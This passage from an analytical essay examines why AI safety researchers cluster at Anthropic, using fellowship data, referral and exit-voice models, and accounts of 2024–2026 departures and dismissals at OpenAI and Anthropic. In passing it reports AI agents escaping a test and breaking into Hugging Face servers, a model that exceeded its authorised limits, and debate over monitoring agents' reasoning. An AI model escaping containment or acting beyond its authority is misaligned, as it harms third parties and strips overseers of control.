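Only 72 alumni, or 46%, answered the 2024 survey, which implies that there were about 157 in total. About 56 of the respondents worked on alignment or control. The share among all alumni would be 36% if none of the nonrespondents did, and 90% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but alumni who had left the field probably had less reason to answer.

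MATS reports that more than 200 of its alumni work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, Redwood, METR and other organisations combined, but not how many work at each lab. This is the main problem for measuring clustering, because the alumni could be spread evenly or half of them could be at Anthropic.

The analysis of the 2025 survey has a column for alumni at frontier labs, but its figures are hard to believe. It puts between 50% and 100% of respondents from each cohort at a frontier lab, and for several cohorts the analysis also puts 100% at AI safety organisations. The column may be based on a very broad definition of a frontier lab, or it may be wrong.

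Some alumni at labs don't do safety research. utilistrutil lists three whose descriptions of their work fell under AI capabilities. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which trains new models on large amounts of data, and another worked on both alignment and pretraining there. Three is a small number, but it shows that a fellowship meant to make AI safer can also supply a lab with people who make AI more capable.

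### Montgomery's model of referral hiring

Employers in many industries hire people their employees recommend. *Social Networks and Labor-Market Outcomes* (1991), by the economist James Montgomery, explains why this can be worthwhile. His explanation requires only that people tend to know others like themselves, not that anyone shows favouritism.

In Montgomery's model, half of all workers are productive, and an employer can't tell which ones until it has hired them. Each worker in the first generation may know someone in the second, and that person is more likely than not to be of the same type. An employer with a productive employee therefore makes an offer to the person that employee knows, while one with an unproductive employee hires from the open market.

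Suppose there are 100 newcomers, 50 of them productive, and productive employees know newcomers of their own type 80% of the time. If employers hire 25 people through these employees, about 20 will be productive, compared with 12 or 13 if they had picked at random. Of the 75 people left over, only 30, or 40%, are productive. Employers know this, so they offer lower wages on the open market, and people without connections earn less even if they are just as productive as those who were referred. In Montgomery's model, this wage gap widens as people have more connections or become more likely to know others like themselves.

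Montgomery's model is about productivity, but people also tend to share opinions with those they know. If researchers at Anthropic or DeepMind mostly know people who trust their lab, their referrals will bring in more people who trust it, and those hires will in turn refer others who do.

In Montgomery's model, employers learn about a newcomer only from the quality of the employee who knows them. But a fellowship mentor sees the fellow's work for months, so the mentor's recommendation contains much better information. A lab may be hiring its own fellows because it has good evidence that they are the best candidates. Other labs don't have this evidence, even if they would value the same people just as highly.

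### An example with 44% of the staff

Referrals can also make a lab's share grow. The following example uses McAleese's estimates of safety staff at the four companies, and the other figures are invented. Suppose 40% of Anthropic's safety researchers are mentors, compared with 20% at the other three companies, and each mentor refers one fellow to their own employer.

| | Anthropic | The other three companies |
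|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 40 | 50 |
| Share who mentor | 40% | 20% |
| Mentors, and therefore referrals | 16 | 10 |
| Share of all safety researchers | 44% | 56% |
| Share of all referrals | 62% | 38% |

Anthropic has 44% of the researchers but receives 62% of the referrals, because its staff are twice as likely to be mentors. If the companies hired everyone referred and nobody left, its share of the researchers would rise to 48%. If mentoring rates were equal, it would receive 44% of the referrals, and its share of the researchers would stay the same.

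Mentors also refer people to other employers. Suppose each mentor makes five recommendations, four to their own company and one to another, and half of the outside recommendations from the other companies go to Anthropic. Anthropic then receives 69 of the 130 recommendations, or 53%. Outside recommendations weaken the effect, but it still favours the lab with more mentors.

The real mentoring rates are unknown. If all 11 mentors in MATS's Anthropic stream took part in a programme with 100 mentors, Anthropic would supply 11% of them, compared with its 6.5% share of the field's technical safety staff in McAleese's count. This suggests its researchers mentor more than average, but the comparison is rough because Anthropic has grown since the count and some MATS mentors don't do technical research. Nanda's 60 fellows show that one enthusiastic mentor at DeepMind can matter more than several occasional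 ones elsewhere.

### Friends, offices and career advice

Social networks influence people before they have a mentor. Many people in AI safety have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or to the rationalist community around LessWrong, a discussion site. Both communities discussed the dangers of advanced AI long before most machine-learning researchers took those dangers seriously. MATS advertises to this audience on the Effective Altruism Forum. A listing on an effective altruism website, *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, presented the fellowship as a way to test whether a career would suit them.

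80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism, gives free career advice and lists jobs in AI safety. It has generally advised people to judge jobs at frontier labs case by case, because the work can do harm as well as good. Advice like this brings people into AI safety without necessarily sending them to Anthropic.

Advice within a close community may be less independent than it seems. Suppose a newcomer asks five friends where to work and all five say Anthropic. Their agreement is fairly strong evidence if they formed their opinions separately, but it is closer to one recommendation than five if they all got their opinion from the same discussion. A lab's good or bad reputation could spread this way, even among people who know little about the alternatives.

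Shared offices also help people get to know each other. Astra fellows work at Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, and LASR Labs works from the London Initiative for Safe AI. MATS has offices in both places, and Anthropic asks its fellows whether they can work from Berkeley or London. A fellow in one of these offices may have a mentor at Anthropic but talk every day to people with mentors at other organisations. These offices could reduce a single lab's pull while strengthening ties across the field.

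Location can favour other employers too. Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute are based in London, and fellows in the spring 2024 MATS extension visited DeepMind's offices there. MATS sometimes places people in London if they can't get an American visa. Some of them may then take jobs there because they know people in the city.

### Joining Anthropic without considering DeepMind

Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, wrote in a post beginning *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* that he had heard that many safety researchers join Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind. He thought this was a mistake, but said he had no first-hand evidence that it was happening.

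Fellowships could easily lead to clustering. Someone who has spent four months with an Anthropic mentor, written a paper with them and received an offer from Anthropic might never apply anywhere else. Even if they don't think DeepMind is worse, applying there would take time, and they already have an offer.

Xu also suggested that some people had chosen Anthropic for its location. DeepMind had only recently started a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area, so joining its safety researchers before then could have meant moving to another city. One commenter thought that people often didn't know about the good safety work at DeepMind, and two others who worked there encouraged readers to join them. These replies make Xu's remark more plausible, but they don't show how common the problem is. Some people may also have decided against DeepMind for reasons they never told him.

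Researchers could test whether fellowships contribute to the clustering by surveying new recruits about which other labs they had applied to and which they had considered. If most recruits with Anthropic mentors had considered only Anthropic, while those who came through open applications had considered several labs, then fellowships probably do contribute.

### Do fellowships enlarge the field?

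The best argument for fellowships is that many participants might not otherwise have become safety researchers. Kidd argues that without MATS and similar programmes, junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a city with many safety researchers and hope that a mentor answered their emails, while organisations would struggle to grow even with more money. MATS depends on donors who believe this, so Kidd has an interest in making the case. But his argument is plausible, because experienced mentors are scarce and have little time to look for promising strangers.

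The programmes are also large compared with the field. One MATS cohort of 120 is about a fifth of the 620 technical safety researchers McAleese counted in 2025, and MATS is moving to three cohorts a year. Even if Anthropic continues to hire a little over a third of its own fellows, most will go elsewhere or look for other work. Anthropic says it has helped many find safety jobs at other organisations but doesn't say how many.

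A fellowship can increase clustering at one lab and also increase the number of researchers elsewhere. Suppose 40 of 100 people would enter the field without a fellowship, 10 at Anthropic and 30 at other organisations. With the fellowship, 85 enter, 35 at Anthropic and 50 elsewhere. Anthropic's share rises from 25% to 41%, but the other organisations also gain 20 people. If all 85 would have entered the field anyway, with 25 of them joining Anthropic, the fellowship would only have moved 10 people from other organisations to Anthropic.

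Some MATS alumni work at nonprofits such as METR and Redwood or in government at the UK AI Security Institute, and several have founded their own organisations. Hobbhahn says Apollo Research "almost certainly would not have happened" without MATS, because it let potential co-founders see how the others worked before committing.

Kidd compares MATS to an index fund, which invests in many companies rather than trying to pick the winner. MATS supports many kinds of research that don't require access to a frontier lab, including mathematical theory and AI governance. A lab's own fellowship has a narrower purpose, since the lab chooses the mentors and projects and is looking for future employees.

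Still, fellows may change employers after their first job. Fabien Roger worked at Redwood before he moved to Anthropic, where he is now a MATS mentor. An alumni survey taken a few months after a programme ends would list someone like him as working at a nonprofit, even if a frontier lab hired them a year later.

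## What happens at labs that lose safety researchers

When a safety researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic gains a colleague who may attract others. OpenAI loses one, and perhaps someone who would have objected to a rushed launch. If the people most likely to object leave first, a company can become less cautious without anyone deciding that it should. But a company that keeps losing good people has a reason to find out why and fix the cause.

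### Hirschman and Yudkowsky on who leaves first

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice).

Exit helps if losing people hurts the organisation enough to make it improve. Hirschman wrote about cases where this failed, such as the Nigerian railways. The customers who cared most about good service, and were most likely to complain, switched to lorries. Public money covered the railways' losses, so losing these customers didn't force an improvement. He made the same argument about public schools that lose the children of demanding parents, and about organisations that lose their most valuable members.

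Hirschman also distinguished immigrants, who stop caring about the country they left, from émigrés, who keep trying to change it. Safety researchers have good reason to behave like émigrés. Unlike a passenger who escapes a bad railway by no longer using it, a researcher who thinks OpenAI might cause a global catastrophe would be just as exposed to it after leaving for a university.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on the dangers of AI, made a related argument in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, that a group's beliefs can become more extreme when its sceptics leave. Physicists can cool a cloud of atoms by holding it behind an energy barrier that only the fastest atoms can cross. Each atom that escapes takes more than the average energy with it, so the rest become colder. Yudkowsky thought something similar happened to a 1950s flying-saucer cult. The member who left as soon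 as the saucer failed to land was probably one of the more sceptical, and might have restrained the others by staying.

At an AI lab, the people most worried about AI would be the ones who leave, unlike in a cult, where the moderates leave. Suppose ten researchers have worry levels from 1 to 10, one at each level, and anyone at least 3.5 above the average leaves. The average is 5.5, so the researchers at 9 and 10 leave. That lowers the average to 4.5, so the one at 8 leaves too. The other seven stay, and the team's average worry has fallen from 5.5 to 4 without anyone changing their mind.

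Yudkowsky concluded from this that a group should wait to expel a dissenter until well after it seems justified, because once the old outliers have gone, someone who used to seem fairly moderate becomes the new one. His evidence was a few anecdotes, including a split among Ayn Rand's followers and a mailing list that drove out its libertarians, so evaporative cooling is a plausible but not established mechanism.

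### When departures cause more departures

How far the process goes depends on how many further departures each one causes. Call this number *r*. If *n* people leave for reasons of their own and *r* is below 1, the eventual total is about

*n* / (1 − *r*)

If each departure causes an average of *r* more, five initial departures lead to a total of about six when *r* is 0.2 and 25 when *r* is 0.8. If *r* is 1 or more, people keep quitting until few of those who might leave remain.

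A departure is likely to lead to others when the person was a main reason colleagues stayed, or when the person joins a rival that also wants to hire those colleagues. The effect also depends on what the remaining staff conclude. If a respected manager resigns after a year of asking for more compute, people with less influence may decide that asking is pointless.

A lab is more likely to fix the problems that drove safety researchers away if losing them hurts the lab, its leaders understand why they left, and fixing the problems would hurt it less than further departures. The lab also needs some critics who are willing to stay and check the changes. Replacements can help, but only if they are as ready to object as the people who left.

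Hirschman's theory is about people who leave because they are unhappy with an organisation, so it doesn't fit every departure. A researcher who moves for a better job may have had no complaint, and one whom the lab dismisses might have preferred to stay and argue. All three kinds of departure leave the lab with fewer safety researchers, but they are evidence of different problems.

### OpenAI in 2024

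In May 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* named eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI. Sutskever and Leike, who led the Superalignment team, had resigned that week. William Saunders, who worked for them, had resigned in February, and Ryan Lowe, another alignment researcher, had left in March. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, and Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on policy, had left by the end of April. OpenAI had reportedly fired the other two, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov of the Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information.

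Leike raised his objections inside OpenAI before he left. He said he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some time" before he reached a breaking point, and that his team had struggled to get compute. Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He also said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company later, which makes his explanation more credible than most.

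These departures followed the boardroom crisis of November 2023, when the board fired Altman and 95% of employees signed a letter demanding that it reinstate him and resign. According to Transformer, Leike, Kokotajlo, O'Keefe and Aschenbrenner appeared not to have signed, although Leike did call on the board to resign. Roughly 40 of the company's 770 or so employees did not sign, and they could see from the letter how heavily outnumbered they were. If Transformer was right, at least a tenth of that group had left within six months.

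OpenAI then closed the Superalignment team and said it was integrating the group "more deeply across its research efforts". Integration could be an improvement if alignment researchers work with the people who train the models. But closing the team also removed a group whose leaders could ask for compute for it and complain publicly when they didn't get it.

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune that the number of people at OpenAI working on the long-term safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He said people had given up individually rather than left in a coordinated protest. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems and believed in its scientific approach to risk, which gives no reason to revise his numbers. Kokotajlo was a critic who had already left the company, so he was estimating partly from outside, but he knew the teams well.

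McAleese's rough estimate of 15 for September 2025 is close to Kokotajlo's 16. They may have counted different kinds of people, but their estimates fit a sharp fall followed by a plateau better than a continued decline. Because the rest of OpenAI was growing fast, though, even a stable team would have become a smaller share of the staff.

### From Vallone's move to the merger of July 2026

Andrea Vallone joined Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026, working under Leike. She had spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded the Model Policy research team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. In her last year there, she led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or poor mental health.

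An earlier departure looks like it made her move easier, since a senior person who leaves becomes a contact at the rival company. But The Decoder reported no complaint from her about OpenAI, and she may simply have wanted the job. The subject was also under great pressure after several families sued over the deaths of people who had talked to chatbots, and other labs would have wanted anyone who had led research on it.

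In February OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, a small group it had set up in 2024 to promote the company's mission among its staff and the public, and moved its members to other work. Despite its name, the team did little technical alignment research. Its closure is therefore better evidence of a change in who was responsible for reminding the company of its purpose than of a change in how many people were testing its models.

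The July reorganisation affected technical safety work more directly. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Wired report that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Lilian Weng as head in 2024. His work included model alignment and tests for dangerous abilities. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

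Stan pointed out that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. Whether that weakens safety depends on how the research lead runs the organisation. Glaese can see problems early in a model's development and change how her researchers train it. But if she wants to release a model and the safety team objects, she is in charge of both sides, and the objection may never reach the chief executive.

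*OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) described a series of departures that summer as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, and said that several former employees had already moved to Anthropic. An approaching share sale can persuade people to stay to keep their equity, or make them rich enough to leave, so departures around that time are harder to attribute to safety concerns.

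### Three dismissals and a resignation in October 2026

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak worked on safety and the other two on alignment, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the accusation included passing material to an outside safety organisation.

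The dismissals followed an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let staff from METR, and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR, work in its offices for six days to investigate. Korbak was their main technical contact. METR published a detailed report in late August.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing one of the best ways to catch misbehaviour, which is monitoring its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too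 much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

The three told OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in a letter that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let third-party safety monitors work inside the company. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before he shared them with other companies.

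OpenAI's research leaders denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said their investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but did not say what it was. They agreed that the industry needed a commitment to keep models monitorable, and promised to announce contracts with outside assessors within weeks.

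Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, thought OpenAI's reasons were probably pretexts, since it gave each of the three people a different one but dismissed them all in simultaneous meetings. He cites later Journal reporting that traced the dismissals to a leak investigation. The pattern is suspicious, but OpenAI could also have found in a single investigation that the three had broken different rules.

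Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what information the researchers shared. OpenAI has a legitimate need to protect secrets, and safety researchers are not entitled to leak them. But whoever is right, colleagues who cannot tell what the three did wrong may avoid outside safety groups altogether, even when contact is permitted. A clear explanation would have deterred them less than a vague one, though employment law and the company's wish for privacy may have prevented it.

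David Robinson resigned soon afterwards. Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* says that in three and a half years he had helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. He criticised OpenAI's reliance on "iterative deployment", in which it releases a system and strengthens the safeguards when problems appear. He wanted safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power.

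Robinson explained his decision in an essay in The Atlantic. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying he was joining "a parade of former colleagues" who had decided the current path was unacceptable, though he doesn't say their exits caused his own. OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

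### Sorting the departures by type

The table includes the people above and John Schulman, whose farewell message defended OpenAI.

| How they left | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Resigned with a public complaint about safety | Leike, Kokotajlo | Robinson |
| Joined a rival without a reported complaint | Schulman | Vallone |
| Dismissed | Aschenbrenner, Izmailov | Korbak, Wang, Balesni |
| Reason unclear when news of the departure broke | Sutskever, Saunders, Lowe, O'Keefe | Heidecke |

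Only three of these 15 people clearly fit Hirschman's account when they left. Saunders became a fourth when he later criticised OpenAI's approach to safety in testimony to the US Senate. Leike also ended up at Anthropic, so a list based on where people went would have counted him as hired away by a rival.

The five dismissals fit Yudkowsky's warning about expelling dissenters better than they fit Hirschman's theory of exit. But the table leaves out people who left quietly and those who stayed, so readers can't use it to estimate what share of OpenAI's safety staff left in protest.

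### Evidence against a simple decline

OpenAI has rebuilt its safety staff before, hiring Leike after Amodei's group left. In early 2026 it reportedly hired its head of preparedness from Anthropic. If so, at least one senior safety specialist moved in the opposite direction from most. Unlike a disappointed insider, a new head can ask for changes as a condition of taking the job, but they need time to learn which informal promises the company has broken.

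The company has also kept publishing safety research. In response to the October letter, it cited its studies of monitorability, the tests it had released for others to use, its alignment blog and the safety report for its GPT-6 Astra model. These are good evidence that the work was happening, but weaker evidence of whether it will continue, because papers can appear long after the researchers have left.

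The most persuasive counterexample is OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September the company shelved the model's planned release over safety concerns, after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Somebody at OpenAI was still running serious tests, and its leaders accepted a commercial cost because of the results, so the departure of safety researchers cannot have removed everyone willing to deliver bad news.

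OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is weak evidence that internal objections work as well as they used to. After the Hugging Face incident, releasing another model that exceeded its authority could have been disastrous for OpenAI's business, so even an entirely selfish company might have held it back. The same leaders dismissed three safety researchers only days later. They may have been right both times, or they may have been cautious about the model but intolerant of the critics.

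The Hugging Face incident doesn't prove that the earlier departures made OpenAI less safe, either. Anthropic, which has far more safety researchers, has also had incidents in which its safety controls failed. Blaming the departures would require evidence that someone who left would probably have prevented a particular failure, for example by insisting on a stronger barrier around the test. OpenAI's internal records might contain that evidence, but its public statements don't.

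### Google DeepMind

DeepMind has lost people to Anthropic too. Nicholas Carlini's move in 2025 fits Hirschman's theory fairly well. He said he left because he disagreed with DeepMind's leaders about their support for high-impact security research.

Public information doesn't show the rest of the pattern at DeepMind. The lab seems to have had no equivalent of the Superalignment closure or the October dismissals, and its safety work has spread to the San Francisco Bay Area. It may have lost several good people without their departures leading to more.

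A lab's rules may also make trouble harder to see. Researchers waiting out a noncompete clause have little reason to criticize their employer, and stricter review of publications makes it harder for those who stay to reveal a weakness. A lack of public complaints could therefore mean that staff are satisfied, or that they find it hard both to leave and to speak up.

### The threat to leave

Researchers who stay can still use the possibility of leaving as leverage. Wiblin argues that companies give in to criticism partly because many of their employees want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear that staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. He thinks such pressure has achieved a remarkable amount given how little effort has gone into it.

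In the week Superalignment ended, for example, Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman apologised within days, and the company released former staff from the agreements. OpenAI gave up little by doing so, and the press coverage was itself embarrassing, so fear of losing staff was probably only part of the reason.

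The largest show of staff power at any lab was the 2023 letter that helped Altman return to OpenAI. It worked because the board faced losing almost all of the company's staff. Most signers were not safety researchers, and the board members they opposed included Sutskever. Staff can use this leverage to get what they want from a company, which may or may not make it safer.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of nearly a dozen AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Amodei urged an industry-wide slowdown in an essay with nearly the same title, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. The letter may have made it easier for them to say this. But the Hugging Face attack also happened in July, and it would have alarmed the companies' leaders even without the letter.

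If a researcher thinks every lab is moving too fast, resigning to join another one does not solve the problem, but a joint letter lets employees of all the labs ask for the same change. Hirschman saw a similar difference between a few talented people rising out of a disadvantaged group and the group organising to improve its position. When those few leave, the group can lose people it needs. However, signing a letter requires much less sacrifice than quitting, and employers know that many signatories will stay whatever happens.

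### How clustering changes leverage

A larger safety team doesn't always have more power. Suppose, using invented figures, that safety researchers ask their lab to delay a launch. The delay would cost the lab $30 million, and each researcher who leaves would cost it $5 million. Whatever the team's size, the lab agrees if it expects to lose more than six people.

| Safety researchers | Chance each leaves if refused | Expected departures | Lab's decision |
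|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 4 | Refuses |
| 40 | 20% | 8 | Agrees |
| 15 | 50% | 7.5 | Agrees |
| 8 | 50% | 4 | Refuses |

The team of 15 gets the delay and the team of 40 may not, because members of the smaller team are more willing to resign. But if seven of the 15 have already left, the remaining eight no longer have enough leverage. Support from other employees could matter far more. If 1% of a 3,000-person company would also resign, that adds 30 departures, which should be enough to make the lab agree in every case.

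OpenAI's remaining safety researchers resemble the smaller teams. Anthropic would like to hire many of them, so their threats to leave are believable. But having that option also tempts them to leave without first pushing for changes, and each departure weakens the bargaining position of those who stay. OpenAI's leaders might even welcome the departure of a persistent critic. The threat is therefore strongest when it comes from people the company needs for its models as well as its safety work, as it needed Amodei's group in 2020.

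Anthropic has more safety researchers, and a mass resignation would badly damage a company that presents itself as the careful one. But researchers who consider it the best of the frontier labs have no obvious rival to move to, and would have to take a nonprofit or government job with less compute and usually much less money. Some already gave something up to join Anthropic, such as equity in a previous employer. Hirschman thought that immigrants who had given up a great deal for a new country put off admitting any doubts about it, but complained with unusual force once they did. Researchers who left another lab on principle may behave similarly.

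A researcher's threat to leave DeepMind for a rival is less immediate because a noncompete clause keeps the researcher from working there for months. DeepMind's parent, Google, can also absorb losses that would hurt a smaller company. So DeepMind's safety staff may have more success with requests that its leaders already support.

Staff also need to know what their company is doing before they can influence it. Wiblin criticised Anthropic for privately promoting a draft federal law that would have let only the Commerce Secretary, through a single court, halt the training of a dangerous model. The draft would also have overridden much state regulation. He said the secrecy made it very hard for insiders or outsiders to challenge the proposal. After the draft leaked and drew heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that limited the states, but Wiblin thought the planned changes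 still left them unable to stop a model. He urged Anthropic's employees to keep up the pressure.

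## What pulls researchers away from a safety-first lab

Anthropic's safety researchers have few attractive rivals to move to, but several people left the company in 2026 and explained why. Others may leave because the company has grown so much, or because its November stock-market listing made them rich.

### The rewritten pause pledge

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise to stop training a model if it couldn't guarantee proper safeguards. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company dropped this promise in 2026, and Anthropic's policy page dates the new version to 24 February. According to Axios, as quoted in the blog post *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns, Cites Existential Threat* (armageddonprose), Anthropic will still delay development if it needs to, but only "until and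 unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

Anthropic once had to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Now it has to pause only if it also believes that it is well ahead of its rivals. If OpenAI is about to release a comparable model, Anthropic has no duty to pause, however dangerous its own model is. Anthropic itself decides whether it has a lead.

The best argument for the change is that a pause by one company does little good if the others carry on. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, in a post on 30 November, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He said that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI,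 found a similar position in the company's share prospectus. On his reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside the company) on its own, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

Amodei may be right about this, but the rewrite could still reduce trust in Anthropic. A pledge to pause reassures recruits because it is supposed to hold even when keeping it hurts the company. Anyone who joined partly because of that pledge now has reason to doubt the company's other promises. They can't rely entirely on the Long-Term Benefit Trust either, since Mowshowitz says the founders and employees can together overrule it.

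There is little evidence that anyone resigned because of the rewrite. Mrinank Sharma, the best-known safety researcher to leave Anthropic in 2026, had his last day two weeks before the new policy took effect, although he may have known it was coming. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September, had joined only four months earlier, after the change.

### What Sharma, Coxon and Benton objected to

Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In his farewell letter, which he published as *Why I Left Anthropic*, he told colleagues he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in the organisation and in society. He said people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, but he didn't name any decision he disagreed with. He also praised his colleagues' willingness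 to make difficult choices, and said he had achieved what he came to do and hoped to study poetry.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* made Sharma's complaint sound more specific by linking it to money from authoritarian regimes and work with the US defence department and Palantir, a data-analysis company. These were the outlet's examples, though Sharma may have had his own. He said he had described the pressures in internal documents, including one on transparency and accountability, which confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing.

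Coxon was much blunter, but he wasn't a safety researcher. He had spent three years on pretraining, mostly at OpenAI. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes him as saying that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly". He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic did but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would behave responsibly.

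He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what it would do later, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. His main objection was therefore to the race towards superintelligence, which would apply to any company taking part.

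Joe Benton's departure from Anthropic is more relevant to clustering. He had managed Scalable Oversight, one of its safety research teams. Hindustan Times' *We may not survive this* reports that he said he wanted to work "from the outside" to keep the public informed. He argued that competition leads every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He called for companies to disclose safety incidents and their progress towards AI that improves itself, and for independent checks that they meet minimum standards. His criticism applies to Anthropic, but he directed it at the whole industry.

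*Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Coxon's resignation. It also notes that the company had recently promised to put safety ahead of speed whenever the two conflict.

Two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers replied to Coxon publicly and largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks said companies continue developing AI because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible developers. He works at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make a catastrophe less likely.

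Hubinger, Marks, Coxon and Benton all think the danger is extreme, but two of them stayed at Anthropic. They seem to disagree mainly about where a person can do the most to reduce the risk. Frightening news about AI could therefore push some researchers to leave the company while persuading others to join. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company acknowledged in its prospectus concern about existential risk "within our organization".

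### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers, writers and campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had also signed the statement.

The signatories accuse Anthropic of quietly weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving regulation, and racing, despite its own warnings about the danger, to build AI that can improve itself. They acknowledge that its rivals are in the same race, but single out Anthropic because it "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public".

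The accusation that Anthropic describes itself misleadingly matters for clustering because safety researchers who want an employer that shares their worries have to rely partly on how companies describe themselves. If the accusation is true, some of them are making a mistake in choosing Anthropic.

The list has about 90 signatories, who disagree about a great deal. Some lead PauseAI groups, which want to halt frontier development, while Guillaume Verdon is known for arguing that AI should advance faster. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, so he may have a commercial interest in damaging its reputation. But the list also includes safety researchers such as Stephen Casper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Geoffrey Irving, whose opinions might carry more weight with potential recruits. Nobody on it gives Anthropic as a current or former employer, so it isn't evidence of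 what the company's own staff think.

In his post of 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. That is an answer to criticism of this kind, whether or not he had the statement in mind. If he could show how much, he would have a good reply to the charge that safety is only branding, though it would not satisfy people who think nobody should be building such systems.

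### Growth and the safety-motivated share

People who care about safety can become unusual at a company even as it hires more of them. If a lab grew from 250 employees to 2,500 while the number who joined mainly because they worry about AI risk tripled, their share of the staff would fall by 70%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 250 | 2,500 |
| Safety-motivated staff | 100 | 300 |
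| Safety-motivated share | 40% | 12% |
| Chance that a random team of five includes at least one of them | 92% | 47% |

To keep the share at 40%, the lab would have needed 900 safety-motivated people among its 2,250 additional staff. It found only 200.

The last row shows how this could affect everyday decisions. Before the expansion, almost every team has someone likely to ask whether a launch is safe, but afterwards more than half have no such person. A safety researcher could then have three times as many like-minded colleagues and still spend more time arguing with people who joined for other reasons. Some would leave because of this, as in Schelling's model.

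Anthropic has grown even faster than the invented lab. It had 300 employees when Pasricha counted them, probably in late 2023, and 5,300 by September 2026. Going by the prospectus figures in IBTimes UK, at least 82% of those 5,300 had joined since the end of 2024.

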